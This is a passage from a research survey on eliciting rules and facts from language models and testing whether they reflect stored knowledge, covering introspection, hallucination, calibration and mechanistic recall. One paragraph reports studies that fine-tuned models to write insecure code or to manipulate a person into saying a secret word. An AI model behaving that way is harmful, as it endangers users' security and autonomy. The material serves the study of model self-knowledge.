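GPT-4 drafted the basic rules, human annotators checked them, and the researchers then chained some of them into longer rules. They tested the models on 1,104 rules, each paired with a version that has the opposite conclusion, here that the person *can* eat the food. A model got credit only if it accepted the original and rejected the opposite, so always answering yes would score zero and guessing would score 25%.

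GPT-4 and two GPT-3.5 models all did worse than people, especially on rules with several conditions. The GPT-3.5 models also did much worse when a rule was written in symbols instead of English, while GPT-4 did about equally well with both. But GPT-4 tended not to accept a conclusion unless the rule listed every necessary condition, so it could draft a rule and later fail to accept it. The test checks only whether a model accepts a rule as a statement, not whether it follows the rule in particular cases.

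Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, came closer to the five-step test. They gave models strings of five words, labelled true or false according to a simple rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The models first labelled new strings, some with unusual changes such as a misspelled key word, to check that they had learned the intended rule and not a similar one. They then had to state the rule in their own words.

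On the three kinds of rule that each model handled best, GPT-3 stated the rule correctly 7% of the time and GPT-4 72%. Sherburn and colleagues also *fine-tuned* GPT-3 (trained it further on a small set of examples) until it labelled more than 90% of strings correctly for ten kinds of rule. When they asked this version to state its rules, it got none of 200 right. Training it on correct explanations helped little, and it still never stated seven of the ten kinds of rule correctly.

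GPT-4's 72% is limited evidence of self-knowledge, because GPT-4 could work out the rule from the dozens of labelled strings in the prompt without knowing anything about how it had labelled strings itself. The researchers also warn that even if a stated rule matches the model's labels, the model may not be using it. For example, a model could follow the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word, and nobody would notice unless a test string contained "zyrpluk".

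### What newer models do

In *Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs*, Gandarela de Souza, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) had models write Prolog rules to explain a set of facts and examples, with a Prolog interpreter reporting the errors after each attempt. The largest models, including GPT-4o, were competitive with Popper, a program designed for learning such rules. All of these models are now old, and later ones are much better at this kind of task. The researchers scored the rules on separate test examples, not on the model's own answers, so the scores don't show whether a model would follow its own rules.

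A small pilot in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) tested how well a frontier model could apply rules and write them down. The model saw a public rule and records of how particular parties had departed from it. It then decided 347 of 360 new cases correctly (96.4%). The rules it wrote down after seeing 30 records gave the right decision for 96.9% of all possible inputs. The pilot didn't show the large gap that Qiu and colleagues found between writing a rule and applying it.

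However, both percentages measure agreement with the true rule, so the model's decisions and its stated rules may be wrong on different inputs. In two calls with identical input, the model made the same decisions on the test cases but wrote rules that disagreed on 450 inputs. At most one of those rules can match what the model would decide on all 450. An inspector who had made only one call would have seen a single plausible rule and had no reason to doubt it. The pilot used only six calls, so it can't show how common such disagreements are.

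### Rules that researchers planted

A model's description of itself is easier to judge when we know the right answer. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) created such a case by hiding facts in training data. They gave five cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict how far and in which direction these cities lie from known ones. The training data never included the five cities' real names. All the known cities in the data were at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't simply pick a near neighbour.

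The researchers then asked which city the name stood for, with no distances in the prompt. Ten fine-tuned copies gave the right city 56% of the time on average. When the copies picked the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%.

In another experiment, GPT-3.5 learned 19 simple functions from pairs of numbers. One pair might show that a function with a random six-letter name turns 19 into 6. When asked what the function computes, GPT-3.5 could answer `lambda x: x // 3`, which is Python for dividing by 3 and rounding down. An inspector can run this tiny elicited program on new numbers and compare the results with the model's own outputs. GPT-3.5 could define most of the functions, but struggled with those that combine multiplication and addition.

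To check that these were not lucky guesses, Treutlein and colleagues compared how often the model gave a definition for the right function with how often it gave the same definition for the others. A model that named one of the 19 functions at random would be right about 5% of the time. They also tried putting up to 200 training examples into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, which did worse than the fine-tuned copies. This suggests that the fine-tuned copies probably worked out the answer during training, rather than recalling examples and solving the puzzle when asked.

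This looks like the opposite of the zero out of 200 that Sherburn and colleagues got from GPT-3. They used an older model and fine-tuned it on a few hundred examples, while Treutlein and colleagues used about 5,000 for each city. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

Models can describe trained habits as well as facts. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three experiments that Betley and colleagues had introduced earlier. They fine-tuned open models to choose gambles over safe rewards, to write insecure code, or to lead someone into saying a secret word. The training data never described these habits. The researchers then asked direct questions, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?", and counted the answers that fitted the training:

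| Trained habit | Answers that fitted |
|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82–85% |
| Getting someone to say "ring" | 66–72% |
| Getting someone to say "spring" | 56–68% |

(The ranges cover a very small and a larger fine-tuning method.)

These results are probably the best evidence that a model can describe what it learned only from examples. Common text can't explain them, because nobody had written about City 50337 before the experiment. But Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly the whole effect by adding one fixed list of numbers to the network's internal activity. So in the case of the gambles, training may just have pushed the model towards anything risky, including the word "risk", and the model may have answered correctly without using any information about its own choices. Its description would still be accurate and useful to an inspector, but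 it wouldn't show that the model had examined itself.

The experiments also made the task easier than it would be for ordinary knowledge. Each model saw thousands of examples of one narrow pattern in a uniform format, whereas a model's main training text is mixed and full of irrelevant material. Even so, the models were unreliable. When Treutlein and colleagues hid a pair of functions without naming them, GPT-3.5 identified the pair only somewhat more often than chance. The experiments therefore show that a model can state an unwritten rule, but not how often it would do so for rules that nobody planted.

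### Can a model predict its own answers?

If a model can observe something about itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning one model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and a second model to predict the first model's answers from the same data. The first model's predictions were more accurate. When the researchers changed the first model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed too.

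Song and colleagues object that two models with different training data may differ in many ways, so one could be better at predicting itself without any introspection. They compared nearly identical models in their own study of grammar and found no advantage in self-prediction. They also point out that Binder and colleagues had to train the models for self-prediction before the effect was strong, and an inspector usually works with a model that hasn't had this training.

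Other tests of models without special training have had weak results. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models had to judge whether they had written a text at a high or low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. They did no better than chance, and no better than another model judging the same texts.

According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Laine and colleagues put models in situations where two decision rules applied equally well and asked which one they would follow. Every model they tested did only slightly better than chance, although several, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, were fairly good at predicting their own outputs in general. If an elicited program has two conflicting rules, like those about Nixon the Quaker and Republican, asking the model which one it applies probably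 won't be enough to find out, and a separate test may be needed.

Even an accurate prediction can come from a stored description. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to have random preferences, which the models then reported correctly. Off-the-shelf models couldn't guess these preferences. But the fine-tuning could also have stored a fact such as "I care a lot about price", which the model then retrieved. This makes no difference to behavioural fidelity as long as the report is right, but if someone later changes the model's behaviour, the stored description might stay the same and no longer match it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence on models' access to their own states mixed.

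### Matches that come from common text

A model's stated rule can match its answers just because both repeat common text. Suppose a model generates the rule that birds lay eggs, and then answers that robins, eagles and penguins all lay eggs. A different model would give the same answers, and an encyclopedia contains the same facts, so we learn little about this particular model from the match.

The model's mistakes are a better test of an elicited program than its answers overall. Suppose a program predicts 95 of a model's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, and the model answers 93 of the questions correctly. A list of correct answers would predict those 93. If the program also matches all 93, it predicts only two of the model's seven mistakes, which should matter more to an inspector looking for false beliefs than the overall score.

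Another control is to elicit the rule from a second model and check whether that rule predicts the first model's answers equally well. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a similar comparison using explanations instead of rules. For every model family in the study, a model's own explanations helped a predictor more than explanations from other families did, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contained something specific to the model.

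*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Explanations from a small and a very large Qwen model did not help five predictors, which ranged from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The paper suggests the two studies may disagree because they used different kinds of task. If so, good results on one kind of task wouldn't justify trusting a model's stated rules on another.

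Two models can also agree on a rule that is wrong. In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, researchers asked two open models to adjust a decision rule to fit a set of records, and both left out the same term. Their versions fitted every record but gave 1,575 wrong decisions across the full range of inputs. To find the mistake, someone would have had to test cases that weren't in the records and in which the missing term changes the decision.

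## Was the claim stored, or composed to fit the request?

A language model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because its training text contained that fact, or because her name looks Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show that a correct answer doesn't reveal how the model reached it. A *reconstruction* is a plausible statement that a model composes while answering, rather than a stored fact it recalls. In an elicited program, a recalled fact and a reconstruction become the same line, `born_in(astrid_lindgren, sweden)`.

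A program whose claims the model composed on request can still be accurate, and it can match the model's other answers if the model keeps guessing the same way. Whether the claims were stored matters when an inspector wants to know what the model learned in training. For example, if a model produces somebody's home address, that is a privacy leak if the address was stored and only an error if the model made it up.

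### How a claim can appear without a stored fact

Suppose an inspector makes up an author, Elsa Norrvinge, and a crawler collects these lines about her:

```
instance_of(elsa_norrvinge, author).
born_in(elsa_norrvinge, stockholm).
citizen_of(elsa_norrvinge, sweden).
wrote(elsa_norrvinge, the_winter_house).
wrote(elsa_norrvinge, the_summer_house).
```

No text about her exists, so the model can't have recalled any of this. If the crawler's prompt requires an `instance_of` line, as GPTKB's does, the model has to write one. Her name sounds Swedish, so Stockholm is a reasonable guess for her birthplace. The second title copies the pattern of the first, much as GPT-4o-mini numbered its invented Officers K.I.T.T. in sequence.

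The model could have inferred the citizenship from the birthplace, and when the subject is real, it is hard to decide whether such an inference counts as knowledge. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, point out that someone can predict Barack Obama's nationality from his birth in Honolulu and Honolulu's location in the United States. If a model stores those two facts and works out the third when asked, it has composed the answer, yet it would be odd to say that it doesn't know Obama's nationality. A logic program's knowledge includes every atom that follows from its clauses, even those nobody wrote down, and the same standard would count the model's derived answer as knowledge.

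But a guess from a name is also an inference, based on the premise that people with Swedish names usually come from Sweden. The difference seems to be that Obama's nationality follows from stored facts about him, whereas the guess uses only Norrvinge's name.

### Prompts that supply the answer

Early research on BERT showed how much of an answer can come from the question. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared BERT's performance on two sets of facts with the same 41 relations. In the usual test set, from Petroni and colleagues, a few answers account for many of the facts. In the second set, which Cao and colleagues built, every answer to a relation is equally common. BERT's accuracy was 30.4% on the first set and 16.5% on the second.

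BERT had kept giving the popular answers. Its five favourite answers for each relation made up 52% of its guesses on the new set, although the five most common correct answers covered only 8% of the facts. Its guesses also followed a similar distribution when the researchers deleted the subject and left only "was born in" between two blanks. (Some of the drop may have another cause. A set with evenly spread answers contains more obscure ones, and BERT may really know less about those.)

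The clearest example concerns where people worked. BERT was right 11.0% of the time with the prompt "used to work in" and 40.3% of the time with "was born in". The second prompt is about birthplace, but the answers it makes more likely happen to be common ones in the test.

Researchers had also begun to tune prompts automatically on known facts. Zhong and colleagues used 800 examples per relation and raised BERT's accuracy to 48.6%. To see whether the extra facts came from BERT or from the examples, they also tuned prompts for an untrained copy of BERT with random weights. These prompts still produced some correct answers, mostly by making the model repeat the most common answer for each relation. A simple word-counting program with no language model reached 24.6% by learning patterns such as that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

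Zhong and colleagues then separated the facts that such controls could predict from the rest:

| Prompts | Predictable facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Found by Jiang and colleagues | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| Tuned by Zhong and colleagues | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Better prompts uncovered some knowledge, but those from Jiang and colleagues gained only 1.3 points on the facts that were hard to guess. An optimised prompt can therefore make a model seem to know more than it does, although an ordinary prompt may miss some of what it knows.

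Examples in a prompt also help with guessing. When Cao and colleagues put ten example facts before each question, BERT's accuracy rose to 36.2%, mainly because the examples showed what type of answer to give. BERT named a city more often when the question called for one, but was no better at picking the right city. Among candidates of the right type, the correct answer moved up the ranking in 33% of cases and down in 31%. In a long list of triples, the earlier lines may act as examples for the later ones, so a well-formed object of the right type is weak evidence of recall.

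These figures apply to BERT, not to current models, but the control works with any of these models. An inspector can replace the subject with an unknown name and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the prompt alone is enough to produce the answer.

### Repeating the crawl

Repeating a crawl seems likely to help catch guesses, since a model that makes something up may make up something else next time. In the main experiment of their small crawls, Giordano and Razniewski ran the same crawl with GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each of three topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the companies in Germany's DAX 40 stock index. All 30 crawls ended on their own. The television crawls found an average of 163 entities and the stock index crawls an average of 274, far fewer than the Babylon crawls.

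For Babylon, Giordano and Razniewski then varied one thing at a time:

| What differed between runs | Average number of entities | Exact overlap | Close matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,670 | 33% | 58.3% |
| Seed | 1,683 | 33% | 57.9% |
| Nothing, but temperature 1 instead of 0 | 1,706 | 32% | 57.2% |
| Model | 1,122 | 27% | 49.7% |
| Prompt language | 3,896 | 6% | 28.1% |

Exact overlap is the number of entity names that two runs share, divided by the number that appear in either. Close matches also include names with very similar embeddings, such as "Marduk" and "God Marduk". The row for models covers only the three models whose crawls ended. For the language comparison, the researchers first translated the names into English, which adds errors.

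The size of a crawl was therefore much more stable than its contents. The prompt may partly explain this, since, like GPTKB's, it suggested 5 or 10 facts for less popular subjects. The same ten triples about the goddess Ereshkigal appeared in most runs, often with no others.

Temperature made almost no difference. At temperature 0, a model should always choose its most probable next word, so ideally the ten runs would have been identical. GPT-4.1-mini's answers still varied. The crawl magnified the variation, because when a name was missing from one list, the crawler also missed everything it would have found from that name. Giordano and Razniewski looked at 20 entities that one run found and another missed. For ten of them, the second run had never reached the entity that led to them. Five appeared in the second run under a slightly different name, three lacked the relevant relation, and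 the software had classified two as ordinary phrases.

Prompt language mattered most. The Turkish crawl found 412 entities, while the Italian one had found 11,759 when the researchers stopped it after 96 hours. The German and French crawls didn't end either. All three kept generating longer names for things they already had, such as "government of Elam" followed by "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Teuken, a European model, kept adding syllables to a king's name, as in "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu", and each version counted as a new entity. If a crawl on a narrow topic never ends, that is good evidence that the model is composing names.

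The ten identical Babylon crawls produced an average of 11,671 triples each, of which about 28% appeared in no other run and 10% appeared in every run. Together they produced 53,320 different triples, of which only 1,160 appeared in all ten. These combined figures understate how alike the runs were, because a triple found in one run counts as much in the total as one found in ten. Differences in wording account for some of the mismatches.

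Giordano and Razniewski recommend combining runs. For their published knowledge bases, they kept triples that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. They didn't check accuracy, so we don't know whether the recurring triples were true more often.

A model that gives the same answer to different wordings of a question may also be guessing. Saynova and colleagues gave three older models, GPT-2 XL and two versions of Llama 2, incomplete sentences about invented people. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the same question. GPT-2 XL gave more than 8,000 confident answers about these people, typically by matching a name to a country. The researchers were collecting examples of this, so the number isn't a rate. They also examined 1,209 correct answers from GPT-2 XL that earlier research had used to study recall. The model had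 probably relied on cues such as names in 510 cases, and 365 were about subjects so obscure that it had probably not memorised the fact.

The opposite mistake is to discard everything that fails to recur. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) reports that models hold more knowledge than even the best single prompt brings out. In the Babylon crawls, two runs gave the same seven triples about the Celestial Bull, a monster in the Epic of Gilgamesh, and the other eight gave none. The model is unlikely to have invented the same seven triples twice, so it probably has a settled answer about the monster that the crawler rarely reached.

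### Triples or sentences

In one comparison, GPT-3 returned a smaller share of wrong objects when it completed triples than when it answered questions in English, even though a request for triples might encourage a model to fill every slot. *Prompting as Probing* (Alivanistos, Báez Santamaría and colleagues, 2022) tested both formats on 12 relations, with four worked examples in each prompt. With triples, 70.7% of the objects that GPT-3 returned were correct, compared with 65.8% for English questions. GPT-3 found about 66% of the correct objects with either format.

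On average, triples produced fewer wrong answers but no more right ones. The effect varied by relation. Triples did much better than English questions for a company's parent organisation (58.7% against 38.5% correct) and worse for people's professions (66.9% against 71.3%). The researchers wrote the questions by hand and didn't compare different wordings systematically, so part of the gap may come from the wording they chose.

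The way a prompt represents "no answer" also affects what the model claims. Fiji shares no land border with any country, so the correct list of its neighbours is empty. Alivanistos and colleagues showed GPT-3 examples of such cases, written either as an empty list or as the word "None". Switching from the empty list to "None" raised the share of correct answers about parent organisations from 58.7% to 76.7%, perhaps because it made doubtful answers easier to leave out, but lowered the share for places of death from 82% to 78%. An inspector can ask each question in both formats and mark the claims that appear in only one, but agreement between formats has the same weakness as agreement between runs.

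### Names that don't exist

Invented subjects provide a cleaner test, because a model cannot have a stored fact about them. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 62,000 names by recombining parts of real ones. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and a pattern from battle names produced "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any name that appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

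When asked what an invented thing meant, six small models from 2023 to 2025 gave information about it 33.4% of the time. They failed 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Asking what something means assumes that it exists, and so does a crawler's request for facts about a subject, even if the prompt allows an empty list. Before collecting triples about a subject, an inspector could therefore ask in a separate conversation whether it exists.

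Llama 3.1 8B answered as if the thing were real in 7.3% of cases, compared with 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models and reasoning models were often worse than small general-purpose ones. The commercial models in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, date from 2025. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a similar difference between models for people's names, with some refusing when they don't recognise a name and others always writing a confident biography.

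These rates affect how far an entry in a crawl can be trusted. Suppose a crawler sends a model 800 names the model knows and 200 it doesn't, and the model writes entries for all 800 it knows. At a rate of 7.3%, it would also write about 15 made-up entries, or 2% of all entries. At 73.3%, it would write about 147, or 15%. An inspector can estimate the rate for a particular crawl by adding invented names to the queue.

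The names have to be chosen carefully. *HalluLens* (2025), another benchmark of this kind, uses language models to invent some of its names. It notes that models often recognise their own inventions as fictional, so it uses two models to make up names and a third to combine them. Some of Jung and Gonen's names also have a meaning that someone could work out. "Levamisole dermatitis", for example, would be a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. A model that explains the phrase this way has composed a sensible answer, but their benchmark counts it as a failure.

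A low rate of invention isn't always a sign of self-knowledge either. Jung and Gonen found that the models that declined most often on invented names also tended to decline more often on real ones. A crawl with such a model would contain less fiction but also miss more of what the model knows.

### Asking the model whether its claim is true

An extractor can also question the model about each claim and keep only those it rates as very likely to be true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) tested this kind of self-assessment on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The model answered a question, then judged whether its answer was true. The probability it gave to "True" is called P(True). With a few worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were well *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the answers rated at 80%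 were correct. The results improved further when the model was shown several of its own answers to the same question before judging one.

Filtering claims by P(True) can raise accuracy, but it doesn't separate recall from reconstruction. If 90% of people with a certain kind of name come from Sweden, a model that guesses "Sweden" from the name should give its answer a P(True) of 90%. That score would be calibrated, and the guess would pass most filters. As Kadavath and colleagues say, P(True) is about whether the answer is true of the world, even though the model produced the answer.

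They therefore also trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability of answering it correctly. This probability is called P(IK), for "I know". The models did well on questions like those in training, and this ability partly carried over to other questions, but the estimates there were poorly calibrated. Because a model might just learn which questions are hard for everyone, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. But P(IK) measures how often the answer is right, so reliable guesses count as knowledge here too.

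Calibration can also get worse after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar problem in their own models, though adjusting the temperature largely fixed it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be correct. Since most extractors use chat models, an inspector should check a model's confidence against known facts before choosing a threshold.

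When Alivanistos and colleagues used GPT-3 to filter its own triples, 60.8% of the claims it removed were wrong, so about four in ten were correct. On the final test, filtering raised the share of answers that were correct from 78.2% to 79.8%, but lowered the share of all correct objects that were found from 70.1% to 69.0%. Someone studying the model should keep a record of the rejected claims, as with a constraint solver's reversals.

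Asking a model directly what it remembers may not reveal whether a claim was stored. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) examined a life-science benchmark in which models predict whether clinical programmes advanced. In a separate test, the model was asked for the recorded outcome instead of a prediction and could answer "unknown". When it did give an outcome, it matched its earlier prediction 93.7% of the time. The programme counts it gave also tended to rise with those in the source database, which suggests that it had stored some of the records. But the outcomes it gave barely changed with the request, so an inspector couldn't have used the wording of the question to tell a remembered outcome from a predicted one.

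### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that ordinary training produces such guesses and that the usual tests reward them.

Their argument about training concerns facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, there are probably many more that it never mentions. A model that imitates the text will still tend to answer questions about those people in the usual way, with a date. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability, the model's error rate is at least

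*s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, *E* is 364. If *N* is 100 million and *s* is 20%, the error rate is at least 18% minus *δ*. The result applies to models that have only learned to predict text, because later training can be used to change how often they decline to answer.

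Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who optimise for these scores would therefore favour models that guess. Kalai and colleagues explain this incentive convincingly, but they don't measure how much of the guessing comes from it. Another source of guessing, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, is that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones.

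*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents this account alongside a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the proof counts any output that differs from the correct answer as a hallucination, which would presumably include "I don't know."

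Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper says 2, but its formula gives 3.) Answering with 60% confidence loses 0.6 points on average, while answering with 90% confidence gains 0.6.

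An extractor could put the same rule in its prompt, run the crawl at several thresholds, and first check the claims that disappear as the threshold rises. But a chat model trained on ordinary scoring may not follow the rule, just as DeepSeek-V3 gave a birthday despite the words "if you know". Including invented names in each run would show whether the stated threshold has any effect.

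## What do measurements inside the network add?

In the invented whale example, two networks gave the same answers and yielded the same program, but only one derived the answer about gills from the belief that whales are fish. Asking more questions won't reliably distinguish such networks, so researchers examine *activations*, the numbers a network computes while it processes a text, and change them or the weights to see whether the answers change. Outsiders can do this only with open models, so most experiments use fairly small ones.

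### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each one, known as its *representation*. Every layer of the network adds two updates to this list:

*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x*<sub>old</sub> + *a* + *m*

The update *a* comes from *attention*, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The update *m* comes from a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which works on one token at a time. After the final layer, the network predicts the next word from the representation of the last token.

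Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early open models, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They used about 1,200 sentences that each model completed correctly, here with "Apple", and found three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLPs add information about Beats Music to the representation of the name's last token.
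2. Attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the sentence.
3. In the upper layers, attention uses the relation to pick "Apple" out of the information about Beats Music.

Blocking attention in a few layers at a time revealed the order in which information reaches the last token. When that token couldn't read the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

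Geva and colleagues examined what a subject's representation contained by applying the network's final prediction step to it at intermediate layers and listing the top 50 tokens. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the later layers, nearly half of the tokens on such lists also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for switching off attention.

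The lists contain associations as well as facts. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The correct answer to a question was rarely near the top, ranking about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation before attention extracted it.

The three steps don't cover every case. In GPT-2, attention clearly produced the answer for 68.2% of the sentences. GPT-2 may also have guessed some answers rather than recalled them. Geva and colleagues' GPT-2 sample has 1,209 sentences, the same number as the set in which Saynova and colleagues found many probable guesses from names and other cues, so the two may well be the same. If so, the three steps describe how GPT-2 guesses as well as how it recalls facts.

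Later work also gives a more complicated account of where facts are stored. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs play a key role in GPT-style models, but reports that Qwen-based models rely more on attention. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as several mechanisms whose effects add up.

### Relations as linear maps

In Prolog, one predicate such as `plays_instrument` covers every musician. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for something similar inside GPT-J: a single function for each relation that turns any subject's representation into the answer. They tried a very simple kind of function:

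LRE(*s*) = *βWs* + *b*

Here *s* is the subject's representation in a middle layer, *W* is a grid of numbers that multiplies it, *b* is a fixed list of numbers and *β* adjusts the scale. (LRE stands for "linear relational embedding".) The same *W* and *b* must produce "trumpet" for Miles Davis and "tuba" for Carol Jantsch. Hernandez and colleagues calculated *W* and *b* from eight examples per relation. For each example, they measured how slight changes to *s* would change the network's output, and they averaged the results.

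The function's answers matched GPT-J's own on most subjects for 48% of the 47 relations tested. But for the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method agreed with GPT-J more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the executives of 69 companies. GPT-J must recall those names in some more complicated way.

Agreement alone doesn't show that GPT-J uses the linear encoding. Hernandez and colleagues ran the function backwards to calculate how Miles Davis's representation would have to change for the answer to become "guitar". They then inserted the changed representation and checked whether GPT-J answered "guitar". Such edits worked best for the relations where the function best matched GPT-J's answers. For these relations, the function seems to capture something the network uses.

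Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. The linear function matched the model's answer for 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers. The researchers argue that the difference comes mostly from the subject's representation, not the relation. To test this, they measured how strongly the model associated each subject with the answer under the neutral prompt "is known for", which doesn't mention the relation. Across 28 relations, this predicted fairly well how closely the linear function would match the model (a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 is perfect). In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

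They also found two problems with the data that Hernandez and colleagues had introduced:

- The tests count only the first token of an answer. When asked where people studied, OLMo's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a function that always gives "University" would look quite good.
- The model may have someone else in mind. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top associations included "Israel" and "Holocaust", apparently because of a Brazilian rabbi named Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", they were about computer-controlled machining, or CNC.

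The name confusion matters for crawls too. GPTKB 2.0 gives each entity its own ID, but the network may still mix up two people with the same surname.

### Do the weights hold triples?

A knowledge base can store (Beats Music, owned by, Apple) in one row, and deleting that row doesn't affect the others. Nobody has found a row like this in a transformer. Several MLP layers contribute to what the network represents about Beats Music, and attention then selects from that representation. The attention weights also contain some of the links between entities, and Geva and colleagues found single units there that held hundreds of them.

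An experiment by Rohweder and colleagues suggests a better description: the part of the linear function that depends on the country seems to carry a mixture of facts about that country, while the fixed part selects the kind of fact. They separated the functions for capitals and largest cities into these two parts and tested them on 22 countries whose capital isn't the largest city. The fixed part for capitals produced no correct capitals by itself, but it produced 12 when combined with the country part from either function. The fixed part for largest cities produced 12 correct largest cities with its own country part and 8 with the country part from the capitals function.

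So a subject's representation is more like a set of associations than a list of triples, and the relation in the question helps select one of those associations. The triple is still a fair summary of the model's output. But the network may handle the relations in `capital(france, paris)` and `father(X, Y)` very differently, and an inspector can't tell this from reading both in the same program.

### Knowledge that a model encodes but doesn't express

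A network can represent the right answer while it outputs a wrong one. Hernandez and colleagues stated twice in a prompt that the capital of England is Oslo, then had GPT-J complete the same sentence. On 11,891 prompts like this, GPT-J put the true answer first 2% of the time. When they applied the relation's linear function to GPT-J's representation of the subject, the true answer came first 54% of the time and was in the top three 71% of the time.

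GPT-J could answer those questions correctly without the distraction. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model encodes but doesn't express even when asked plainly. They began by defining how well a model knows the answer to a question. Take all the plausible answers, pair each correct one with each incorrect one, and give every answer a score. Then

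*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

*K* depends on where the scores come from. *External* scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or the model's P(True) for it. *Internal* scores can also use the activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score gives a higher average *K* than any external score.

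For the internal score, Gekhman and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the activations for a question and a proposed answer and estimates whether the answer is correct. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW has an engine called the B58. These are the scores for Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
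|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
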